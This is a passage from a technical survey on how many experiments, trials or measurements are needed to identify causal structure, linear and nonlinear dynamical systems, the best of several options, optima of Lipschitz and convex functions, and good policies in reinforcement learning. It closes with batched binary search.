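Typical graphs may be easier than these worst cases. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) allows hidden common causes and assumes unlimited samples and interventions on randomly selected variables, one at a time. The expected number of arrows pointed the wrong way then grows at most in proportion to n. Dense random graphs have on the order of n² arrows, so the share of wrong arrows falls at least as fast as 1/n. The bound on this share stays constant in sparse graphs, which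 have only on the order of n arrows.

Feedback loops alone also require a minimum number of interventions, because the experimenter has to break every loop. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) tests an adaptive method on simulated linear systems whose random variation is not normally distributed. In these simulations, which left out sampling error, the number of interventions came close to the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from every loop.

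Sometimes the causal variables are hidden, and the experimenter can measure only combinations of them. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model, about log d different interventions are enough to recover d hidden variables, the arrows between them and the targets of the interventions, apart from the variables' names and scales. This holds even if the experimenter does not know which variables each intervention changed. The number of interventions grows with d at the same rate as when she can see every variable and knows every target.

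## How long must a dynamical system be observed or driven to identify it?

An experimenter who studies a heated building, a power grid or an aircraft in flight usually cannot start each experiment afresh. The system keeps running, and each measurement begins where the previous one ended. Control engineers call the task of working out such a system's rules from its behaviour *system identification*. The standard model is

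x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The *state* x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at step t, such as how far each of n rooms is above its usual temperature. The *input* u(t) is a list of p numbers that the experimenter sets, such as the output of p heaters, and w(t) is random noise, such as the effect of draughts and sunshine. The tables A and B are unknown. A gives the effect of each room's temperature on every room one step later, and B gives the effect of each heater. The data come from a single run of the system, called a *trajectory*.

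### Excitation

Without noise, n + p steps can be enough to identify A and B for a building with n rooms and p heaters. Each step gives one equation per room, and each room has n + p unknown entries in A and B. For ten rooms and two heaters, that is 12 steps.

The equations must also differ from one another. If two rooms always have the same temperature, the data cannot show which of them warms a third. Engineers therefore require *excitation*, which means the states and inputs must vary in every direction.

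With noise, the usual method is *least squares*, which picks the A and B that predict each next state from the one before with the smallest total squared error. How long the run must be then depends on how fast the estimate improves as the run gets longer.

### Why slow systems are easier to identify

In a simple model of an unheated room, x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), where x is the deviation from the room's usual temperature, t is time in hours, and w is noise. If a is 0.9, 90% of any deviation remains after an hour. An error in a causes a prediction error proportional to x, so a step gives more information about a when the room is far from its usual temperature. The variance of the least-squares estimate of a is about the noise variance divided by the sum of x² over the run.

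In the long run, the noise gives x a variance of 1/(1 − a²) times its own. The size of the noise cancels out, and after T steps the estimate has a variance of about

(1 − a²)/T.

A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 steps if a is 0, but 1,900 if a is 0.9. The slower room is easier to identify because each disturbance lasts longer and moves the temperature further. In both cases the error falls as 1/√T, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many steps.

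Earlier theory suggested the opposite, that more readings are needed as a approaches 1. Successive readings are then nearly the same, and the standard proofs counted a stretch of about 1/(1 − a) readings as roughly one independent observation. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) avoids this loss by showing that, wherever the state is, the noise in the next block of steps has a good chance of moving it a certain distance in every direction. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) finds that the loss can also be avoided when the next state depends on several earlier ones.

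No other method can do much better than least squares here. *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2019) applies the change-of-measure bound that gave the minimum number of tosses for telling two coins apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a rival value of a that differs by 2ε predicts a next state that differs by 2εx, so each step adds 2ε²x² of evidence on average. The total must reach ln(1/(2.4δ)). The table gives the minimum number of steps for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), starting from x = 0.

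| a | What happens to a disturbance | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gone after one step | 10,600 |
| 0.9 | halves about every 7 steps | 2,020 |
| 0.99 | halves about every 69 steps | 261 |
| 1 | never fades | 147 |
| 1.1 | grows by 10% a step | 33 |

At a = 0.9, least squares needs about 7,300 steps for this guarantee, less than four times the minimum.

For the last two rows, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error falls as 1/T when a is 1, and exponentially when a is greater than 1. At a = 1.1, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 24 more steps, because the state grows tenfold in that time while the noise stays the same. Few experimenters can let the state grow like this for long.

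### Many variables

With n variables, the error depends on the direction in which the state moves least. Let λ be the variance that noise builds up in that direction, relative to the variance of the noise in one step. For a stable system in which noise acts equally on every variable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that after a long enough run the error in A is at most of order

√(n log(n/δ) / (Tλ)).

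Here λ is at least 1, so the number of steps grows little faster than n. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) finds the same rate when the experimenter must also estimate how the noise in different variables is related.

Sarkar and Rakhlin (2018), in *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, extended the theory to systems with stable and unstable parts, and found an exception where least squares fails to approach the true A however long the run. This happens, for example, when two separate colonies of bacteria both grow by 10% a step. Chance events early on fix the ratio of their sizes, and from then on the state moves along a single line. Least squares then fails even though the signal is far larger than the noise.

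*Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray, 2025) shows that when a system is stable and any two of its variables affect each other equally, every entry of A can be estimated to a fixed accuracy from a number of steps that grows only as log n, though with a large constant. If every disturbance shrinks by at least half at each step, the paper's guarantee of an error of at most 0.1 in each entry, with 95% confidence, requires about 9 million steps for 1,000 variables and 15 million for a million variables.

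### Systems that take exponentially long

These results change substantially if the noise and inputs reach only some of the variables. Suppose 11 rooms lie in a row, the only heater is in the last one, and each wall passes on at most half of any temperature change. A signal crossing all ten walls shrinks by a factor of at least 1,024. Evidence grows with the square of the signal, so each step provides at least a million times less evidence about the far room than about the heated one.

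Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that no method of analysis avoids this problem. For a class of noise-driven systems with n variables, they show that the worst case takes at least

4^(n−3) / (3ε²) × ln(1/δ)

steps. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.6 million steps for ten variables and 1.7 trillion for 20. At one step per second, the second figure is about 54,000 years.

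The class excludes systems in which the noise barely reaches some variable. Including them would make the worst case infinite, because a link could be arbitrarily weak. The exponential growth comes from many moderately weak links in a row.

According to Tsiamis and Pappas, an experimenter who can send random inputs into the end of such a chain can either keep the inputs at a fixed strength and wait exponentially long, or make them exponentially strong. If the apparatus permits it, adding inputs along the chain is better. The *controllability index* is the number of steps that noise or inputs take to reach every part of the system. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that if this index stays small as the system grows, the number of steps needed to identify the system grows only polynomially. In one of their simulations, the number needed rose exponentially with n when the inputs entered at one or two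 places, but much more slowly when they entered at every second variable.

A high index does not always make a system hard to identify. For some simple chains, it is still unknown whether the time needed to identify them grows exponentially. Where it does, the system can also be hard to learn to control, as *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows.

### Choosing the input

Suppose the single room with a = 0.9 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees an hour, and a heating and cooling unit whose effect the experimenter already knows. With the unit off, estimating a with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,900 hours. If she heats or cools at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees an hour, it takes about 195 hours. If she heats steadily at 1.5 degrees an hour, it takes about 25.

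Steady heating uses the same average power as the random input but does better because its effects add up, until the room is 15 degrees warmer than usual. Random heating and cooling partly cancel out. But steady heating would not work well if the effect of the unit were also unknown. A strong unit in a draughty room and a weak one in a well-insulated room can both produce a 15-degree rise, and once the temperature has settled, further readings add little. She would have to change the unit's output from time to time.

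With many variables, the best input depends on A, which the experimenter does not know. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, alternate between estimating A and designing the input:

1. Drive the system with random inputs, for 100 steps by default, and estimate A.
2. Design a repeating input that would move the estimated system as much as possible in its weakest direction.
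3. Use this input, with some random variation added, for three times as long as the previous stage.
4. Estimate A again from all the data, and return to step 2.

As the permitted failure probability shrinks, the number of steps comes within a constant factor of the minimum for any method with the same input power. If each of the n variables retains a fraction 1 − 1/n of its deviation at each step, random inputs need on the order of n times as many steps, even when the input strength for each variable is chosen optimally.

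The error still falls as 1/√T, where T is the observation time. In the steadily heated room, a standard error of 0.001 takes about 1,120 hours, and one of 0.0001 takes about 110,000. Wagenmaker and Jamieson's lower bound on the time needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε² for every input of limited power, including inputs adjusted using earlier results.

How much it helps to design the input, rather than choose it at random, depends on what the experimenter already knows. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) considers the case where the true system is one of a finite list of candidates. Suppose the system has ten inputs, but the candidates differ only in a part that one input drives. Random inputs spread their power over all ten, so identification can take ten times as long as it would if all the power went to that one input. Designed inputs helped much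 less in a simulation where the other candidates were 20 randomly generated systems that differed from the true one in every respect. Designing inputs can also require a lot of computation.

*Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) gives a computationally efficient design that matches the paper's lower bound for all methods whose inputs average zero. However, the guarantee assumes that the experimenter can reset the state, which a single trajectory does not allow.

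### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, a well-chosen input can save exponentially many steps. *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) describes a system that follows one rule while the state is within 1.5 of the origin and another rule beyond that. Under the first rule, each step halves the state and adds an input of length at most 1. An experimenter who starts at the origin and always applies an input of length 1 in the same direction reaches distances of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the state enters the second rule's region after three steps.

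Random pushes in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the state stays at a distance of about 1.15. It passes 1.5 only if several pushes happen to line up, which in 100 dimensions would take well over a trillion steps on average.

Mania and colleagues propose a method that plans a route to the region where the data are least informative, tries to follow it, and then updates the model. The error again falls as 1/√T, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the routes. The experimenter must know in advance which nonlinear terms can appear in the rule, leaving only their coefficients to estimate. The method also requires a reasonable first estimate and fairly small noise.

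Many physical systems have no such hidden region. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that random inputs are enough, with an error that falls as 1/√T, if every term in the rule is *real-analytic*. A power series describes such a function exactly near any point, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Pendulums and drones have rules of this kind. The proof also requires a stable system and bounded noise that is not confined to a few fixed values. Engineers can add the random inputs to a working controller's commands, so the system can keep doing its job while they identify it.

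Smoothness alone does not guarantee this. Musavi and colleagues give counterexamples with functions that have derivatives of every order but are not real-analytic. Such a function can be exactly flat over one region and curve outside it. Even a real-analytic function can closely approximate a sharp switch, so the constant in front of 1/√T can be very large.

When noise is bounded, the number of steps needed can grow more slowly as the required accuracy increases. If the experimenter knows that the noise never exceeds 1 degree, they can rule out any hypothesis that requires 1.1 degrees of noise at even one step. When the noise often comes close to its limit, ruling out hypotheses this way narrows the estimate faster than averaging does. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) shows that, for systems in which the input can also multiply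 the state, the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows only as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. A tenfold gain in accuracy then takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many.

### Hidden variables

So far the experimenter could measure every variable. If some rooms have no thermometer, she can detect their influence only through the rooms that have one. For the symmetric systems that Vu and colleagues study, estimating the direct effects between visible variables still takes on the order of log n steps. Their method needs on the order of n² log n steps to estimate the combined influence of the hidden variables on the visible ones, and n⁴ log n for the part that depends on how the hidden variables affect one another. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer steps.

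Data from the visible variables cannot fully identify the hidden ones, however long the run, because different sets of hidden variables can produce exactly the same visible behaviour. The variables in each of these sets are mixtures of the variables in the others.

### What cannot be hurried

Measuring more often barely helps. In the unheated room, hourly readings must continue for 1,900 hours to estimate the hourly value of a with a standard error of 0.01. If the noise acts continuously and the thermometer is exact, taking readings every minute reduces this time only to about 1,710 hours, because the room still takes just as long to drift away from its usual temperature and return.

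A stronger input shortens the experiment. A heater ten times as strong would reduce the 25 hours to about four, but the room would by then be more than 40 degrees warmer than usual. At that temperature the linear model may no longer hold, in which case the experimenter would be identifying a different system from the one she wanted to study.

Slow systems also delay the benefit of a designed input. Wagenmaker and Jamieson's guarantee applies only after the effects of earlier inputs have died away, which takes on the order of 1/(1 − a) steps, or about 100 if a is 0.99. They think a finer analysis might remove this condition. But if a heater's warmth takes ten hours to reach a distant room, its effect there cannot be measured sooner, whatever the input or method of analysis.

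## How many trials does it take to find what works best, or to explore an unknown environment?

A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know which one works best, but not exactly how well each one works. The number of trials this takes depends on how much trying one treatment reveals about the others.

Options with nothing in common are the hardest case. Statisticians call this problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines with unknown payouts, and call the options *arms*. It dates from the 1930s, when clinical trials motivated it, according to *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016).

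### The best of several options

Suppose each trial of an option returns its average result plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Option A is 0.1 better on average than option B, and the experimenter will accept a 5% chance of picking the wrong one.

By the change-of-measure bound, she needs 2.65 units of evidence against every hypothesis that would change her answer. Under one such hypothesis, A's value is unchanged and B's is just above it. Only trials of B provide evidence against this hypothesis, and each adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 units, so she needs at least 530 trials of B. She also needs at least 530 trials of A to rule out the hypothesis that A's value is just below B's, for a total of at least 1,060 trials.

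Kaufmann and colleagues obtain a stronger bound by moving both options at once. If A and B both move just past the midpoint between them, each moves only 0.05, so a trial of either one adds 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 units. The average number of trials must then be at least 2.65/0.00125, or about 2,120.

With more options, the same argument applies to each of them. An option that is worse than the best by a gap Δ needs trials in proportion to 1/Δ², because only its own trials can rule out that it is secretly the best. The total is therefore of order

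(sum of 1/Δ² over all the options) × ln(1/δ),

where the gap of the best option is its lead over the runner-up. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that, for normally distributed results and small δ, the exact minimum is between two and four times this expression.

If two options are almost equally good, the sum is very large, but the choice between them hardly matters. An experimenter who will accept any option within ε of the best needs on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials for K options. Even-Dar and colleagues showed in 2002 that this many are enough. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2004) that no method can guarantee success with fewer, apart from a constant factor.

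### Equal and unequal gaps

Adaptive choice helps a lot when some options are clearly worse than others. The table uses Garivier and Kaufmann's formula to compare an experimenter who tries all options equally often with one who divides her trials optimally. Both may stop as soon as they have enough evidence, and δ is again 5%.

| Options | Minimum with equal trials | Minimum with the best division |
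|---|---|---|
| 10, nine of them 0.1 below the best | 10,600 | 8,500 |
| 10, one of them 0.1 below the best and eight 1.0 below | 10,600 | 2,200 |
| 1,000, all the others 0.1 below the best | 1,060,000 | 560,000 |
| 1,000, one 0.1 below the best and the others 1.0 below | 1,060,000 | 7,400 |

When every other option trails the best by the same amount, the most efficient way to divide the trials gives the best option more than the others, because every comparison involves it. This saves at most half of the trials that an even split would need. When only one rival is close, about five trials are enough to rule out each poor option, and most of the remaining trials go to the top two. The total number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of options, since each one needs its own trials.

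The experimenter does not know the gaps in advance, so she has to find the best division as she goes. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, called Track-and-Stop, extends Chernoff's procedure to this problem:

1. Estimate the average result of every option from the data so far.
2. Calculate the division of trials that would be best if these estimates were correct.
3. Try the option that is furthest behind its share. If any option has had fewer than about √t of the t trials so far, try that one instead.
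4. Stop when the evidence for the leading option over each of the others passes a threshold.

The third step keeps a few poor early results from making her permanently abandon the best option. As δ goes to zero, the average number of trials approaches the minimum.

At ordinary error rates, finding out how large the gaps are takes extra trials. Chen and Li conjectured in 2016 how many, and two teams proved them right in September 2026: Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, and Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*. Sort the options other than the best into groups whose gaps differ by less than a factor of two. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all of these options, and let p be the share of H that comes from a particular group. Averaged over all the ways of labelling the options,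 the minimum number of trials is of order

H × (ln(1/δ) + the sum of p ln(1/p) over the groups).

The last sum is the *gap entropy*. It arises because the experimenter has to divide her permitted failure probability among the groups. A group that may fail with probability δ' needs about pH ln(1/δ') trials, and the total is smallest if each group gets a share p of δ. This calculation only suggests the formula, but the two proofs show that every reliable method needs at least about this many trials.

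Yao and colleagues give a family of examples in which every group has the same weight. One example has 256 options with a gap of 1/2, 64 with a gap of 1/4, 16 with 1/8, 4 with 1/16 and one with 1/32. Each group contributes 1,024 to H, so the gap entropy is ln 5, or 1.6. This raises the total by about half when δ is 5%, since ln(1/δ) is then 3.0, but by only 12% when δ is one in a million. If all the gaps fall in one group, the gap entropy adds nothing. Both teams also give a single method that comes within a constant factor of the minimum on every problem, apart from an extra term that depends only on the closest competitor.

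*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that when an experimenter has a fixed number of trials and three or more options, no single measure of difficulty describes the lowest error rate she can achieve on each problem. However, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, she needs no more trials than someone who can decide when to stop.

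### Searching for the best setting

Options are often related. Suppose a chemist can adjust ten quantities, such as temperature and pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to reduce the waste from a reaction. She knows only that similar settings produce similar amounts of waste. More precisely, if no quantity changes by more than r, the waste changes by at most L × r. Functions with this property are called *Lipschitz*. She wants to come within ε of the lowest possible waste, where ε is a tenth of L.

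She can divide the space of settings into 5^10 cubes with sides of length 0.2 and measure the waste at the centre of each. The best setting is within 0.1 of some centre, so the waste there is at most 0.1 × L, or ε, above the minimum. This takes about ten million measurements, or about 95 trillion with 20 quantities.

Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that finding near-best settings for d quantities takes at least (L/2ε)^d measurements in the worst case, even if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose later measurements. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, gives a short proof of nearly the same bound. If a method tests too few settings on a system where the waste is the same everywhere, some small cube contains none of them. A second system could have a dip in waste in that cube and be identical everywhere else. The method would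 get the same results from both systems and miss the dip.

The dip is a ten-dimensional version of the hidden interval. Benning (2025) explains in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that measuring slopes as well changes little, because the slope is also zero everywhere outside the dip. Adaptive methods for Lipschitz functions skip any setting that earlier results have ruled out. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that a well-known family of these methods quickly becomes equivalent to testing settings at random as the number of dimensions grows.

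Most functions are easier than the worst case. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) worked out how many measurements each Lipschitz function needs if the experimenter must also prove that her answer is accurate. The number depends on how much of the space has values close to the best one. If the function rises steeply in every direction from its minimum, on the order of log(1/ε) measurements can be enough, because a few measurements rule out large regions. A nearly flat function still needs on the order of (1/ε)^d. Benning studies functions drawn at random. When these have many dimensions, common slope-following methods make almost the same progress every time.

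### When the function is convex

A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no dips apart from its minimum, so a local measurement can rule out settings far away. If only one quantity is being adjusted, the slope at any setting shows which side the minimum is on, so the experimenter can use binary search. Nemirovski (1994), in *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, proves that if the function's values span a range V, log2(V/ε) measurements of value and slope are enough to come within ε of the minimum value. No method can guarantee this with fewer than about a fifth as many. Coming within a thousandth of the range takes at most 10 measurements.

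When the chemist has ten quantities to adjust, she can measure the waste and its slope in every direction at the centre of gravity of the settings that remain. The minimum cannot lie on the uphill side, so she discards that side. Any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least 37% of its volume, however many dimensions it has. To get within a tenth of the range, she has to reduce the volume to (1/10)^10 of the original, which takes at most 51 measurements instead of ten million.

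In general, this method needs on the order of d log(V/ε) measurements. Nemirovski and Yudin proved that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor when the permitted error is small. In the chemist's case, each measurement returns 11 exact numbers (one value and ten slopes), so the total amount of data is also small.

If an experimenter can measure values but not slopes, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as the square of the number of quantities, d. The experimenter can estimate the slope in each direction by changing the quantities one at a time, so a search that takes d measurements with slopes takes about d² without them. Protasov showed in 1996 that about d² exact values are enough, up to logarithmic factors, but for 30 years the best lower bound was only of order d. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*,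 raised it to d²/log d at an accuracy proportional to 1/√d. This bound, whose proof Kerger credits to the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, holds even if the experimenter has unlimited computation and every result is exact to infinitely many digits.

On/off choices can make the number of measurements grow exponentially again. Kerger shows that if the system also has n switches, and the function is convex only for each fixed combination of them, the number of measurements needed is about 2^n × d². In the worst case, each of the 2^n combinations needs its own search.

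### What noise does to the search

When measurements contain random errors, the number of measurements needed grows faster than log(1/ε) in the worst case. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht prove in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) that after T noisy values, the worst-case error of any method is at least of order 1/√T. The bound holds even for *strongly convex* functions, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

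A smooth function is nearly flat around its minimum, so the minimum is hard to locate from noisy values. Suppose two such functions have minima a distance r apart and differ only nearby. Their values differ by only about r², so one noisy measurement adds evidence of order r⁴, and telling them apart takes about 1/r⁴ measurements. Choosing the wrong minimum gives an error of about r², so with T measurements the error is of order 1/√T. The functions' slopes differ by about r, so measuring noisy slopes instead reduces the error to order 1/T. An error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of a million noisy values or a thousand noisy slopes.

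Jamieson and colleagues propose a method that reaches the 1/√T rate using only comparisons that show which of two settings gave the lower value. Knowing the noisy values themselves would reduce the error by at most a factor that does not depend on T.

The table compares these cases for ten quantities and a permitted error of a tenth of the range. The last two rows leave out constant and logarithmic factors. In the last row, the noise is about as large as the range, and the count comes from a bound Kerger cites, in which the error is of order d/√T.

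| What is known and measured | Measurements | If the permitted error is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, exact values | ten million | 1,024 times as many |
| Convex, exact values and slopes | 51 | about 15 more |
| Convex, exact values | 100 | a fixed number more |
| Strongly convex, noisy values | 10,000 | 4 times as many |

### Locks, mazes and delayed results

The effect of an action often depends on what happened before it. *Reinforcement learning* is the study of learning to act in such environments. At each step the learner is in some *state* and chooses an action, which may earn a reward and leads to another state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest setting, the learner acts in *episodes* of H steps, and the environment returns to its starting point after each episode.

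A six-digit combination lock is a small unknown environment. The learner enters one digit per step and earns a reward if the lock opens. If the lock gives no feedback until all six digits are entered, she may need 10^6 attempts. If a light goes out at the first wrong digit, she can find each digit in turn with at most ten attempts, or 60 in total. With 12 digits, she may need a trillion attempts without the light, but at most 120 with it.

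The light helps only a learner who uses it to choose what to try next. Someone who enters digits at random until the lock opens has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, with or without the light.

In both versions, the lock has only two states at each step, depending on whether every digit so far has been right. The light makes the state visible, and without it the environment is *partly observed*. A lock without the light can require A^H attempts if it has H digits with A possible values each. Learning in a partly observed environment can therefore take exponentially many episodes with any method, even if the environment has very few states.

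When the learner can see the state, the number of episodes grows only polynomially. Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, each step can earn a reward of up to 1, and the rules may differ from step to step. The number of episodes needed to find a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best is then of order

S × A × H³ / ε²,

as *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case.

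The formula resembles the one for unrelated options. There are S × A × H combinations of state, action and step, and the learner has to find out how good each one is. An episode's total reward can vary by up to H, so estimating its average to within ε takes on the order of (H/ε)² trials. A maze with 100 rooms, four doors in each and 50 steps per episode has 20,000 combinations. If ε is 10% of the maximum possible reward, each combination needs about 100 trials, for a total of two million episodes, ignoring constants.

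Theorists often instead measure *regret*, the total reward a learner loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. The lowest regret any method can guarantee over K episodes is of order √(SAH³K). According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), Azar and colleagues proved this lower bound in 2017 and gave a method that matches it up to logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) is about those factors.

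### When good features are not enough

A trial count proportional to the number of states is of little use if there are too many states to visit, as with the 2^20 settings of 20 switches. Learners therefore describe each state by a short list of numbers, called *features*, so that what they learn in one state may carry over to others. The features are good if a weighted sum of them predicts how much reward the learner can still earn from each state.

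Du and colleagues show in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that even good features may not help. Their lower bounds on the number of trials grow exponentially with the number of steps in each trial.

In a tree-shaped maze, a learner turns left or right at 20 junctions in a row and reaches one of about a million end points, only one of which has a reward. She has a map and always knows where she is, but no path looks more promising than another, so the maze is as hard as a combination lock with no light to signal partial progress.

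Good features can exist for this maze. A space with several hundred dimensions has room for a million directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If each end point has one of these directions as its features, weights that point along the rewarded end point's direction predict a high value there and values near zero everywhere else. But testing other end points gives almost no information about which direction that is.

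Du and colleagues stress that the difficulty lies in exploration, because the learner in the maze has to find the informative example herself. If she instead received examples from a fixed distribution and only had to predict well on that distribution, polynomially many would be enough.

Their features predict values closely but not exactly. Weisz and colleagues prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that exact prediction is not enough either. In their examples, a weighted sum of the features gives exactly the reward the learner could earn after each action by acting optimally from then on. One action is hidden among exponentially many, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that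 lets her test any action in any state she has already reached.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Unrelated options, hidden dips and locks all make the problem hard because an action can be a serious mistake without its result showing that it was. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general measure of difficulty, the *decision-estimation coefficient*.

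The learner has a current estimate of the system and chooses a random mix of actions. For each hypothesis in the class, calculate

(average reward lost if the hypothesis is true) − γ × (average evidence gained).

The evidence measures how much the hypothesis and the current estimate differ in their predictions of the result, similar to the KL divergence. The number γ (gamma) sets how much lost reward a unit of evidence offsets. The learner chooses the mix of actions that minimizes the largest value of this expression over all hypotheses, and the coefficient is that minimized value. It is small if every mistake that loses a lot of reward would also be informative.

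Suppose the current estimate for the lock without a light is that no combination works. No matter how the learner spreads her attempts, some combination gets at most a millionth of them. If that combination is correct, she loses almost the whole reward and gains almost no evidence, so the coefficient stays near 1 until γ is on the order of a million. For K unrelated options with noisy results, the coefficient is only about K/γ.

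The coefficient leads directly to a method, which chooses at each step the mix of actions that achieves the smallest value. For a class of N hypotheses, the regret of this method over T trials is at most about

T × coefficient + γ × ln N.

With K unrelated options, the best choice of γ makes the bound on total loss about √(T × K × ln N), so the average loss per trial falls as 1/√T. For the lock, the bound becomes useful only after millions of attempts.

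Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every method, in terms of the same coefficient. It reproduces essentially all the lower bounds known for reinforcement learning at the time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains why it is useful for a measure of difficulty to also provide a way to explore. To a first approximation, one algorithm is enough for learning from a fixed set of examples, but it is often unclear which algorithm to use for interactive problems.

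The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, because only the upper bound contains the ln N term. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) closes some of the other gaps but leaves this one. According to *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023), the lower bound compares only two hypotheses at a time, so it does not capture the difficulty of choosing among many. As a result, the bounds can be far apart when the unknown has many dimensions.

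### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All the counts for locks and mazes assume that the learner can start again after a failure. If the lock jams permanently after one wrong combination, she has a single attempt, with a one-in-a-million chance of success that more time or computing power can't improve.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which a learner faces two unmarked buttons. One leads to a permanent reward of 1 per step and the other to a permanent reward of 0, and nothing she can observe beforehand shows which is which. Whatever she does, in one of the two possible worlds she ends up with a reward of 0 with probability at least one half. Her regret in that world grows in proportion to the number of steps, and further experience does not reduce it.

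Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that learning in arbitrary environments is impossible, because a learner can only succeed if she can recover from her mistakes. If she can, her regret over T steps in an environment with S states and A actions is at least of order √(S × A × D × T). D is the environment's *diameter*, the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this is longest. D is larger when a mistake takes longer to undo, and infinite when a mistake can't be undone.

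*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most methods with proven guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Other guarantees compare the learner only with the best she could do from her present situation, so she can meet them even after jamming the lock.

In practice, a person often has to return the system to a starting state. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this a *reset* and proposes counting resets separately, since a robot that has fallen over may need someone to pick it up. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) gives a method for which both the regret and the number of resets grow at most as the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes require at most about ten times as many resets. The guarantee depends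 on assumptions about the environment and does not help if a reset is impossible.

When mistakes are permanent, the learner needs information beyond her own trials. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets her hand a decision to an advisor who knows how to avoid traps, and proves a regret bound when the true environment is one of a finite list. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a mentor in a similar way for environments with infinitely many possible situations. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the regret over T steps grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing that loss to a tenth takes 10,000 steps when n is 1 and 10^22 when n is 10.

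## Can many experiments at once replace many in sequence?

At one test a day, binary search of the dial takes 20 days. An experimenter with several copies of the apparatus can finish sooner by running a batch of tests each day, but needs more tests in total.

Suppose she makes k comparisons at once, evenly spaced over the settings still in doubt. They divide the range into k + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the threshold. With three tests a day, she cuts the remaining range to a quarter each day and finds the threshold among the 1,048,576 settings in 10 days. With 1,023 tests a day, she narrows the settings to 1,024 on the first day and finds the threshold on the second.

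| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | about 100 | about 300 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

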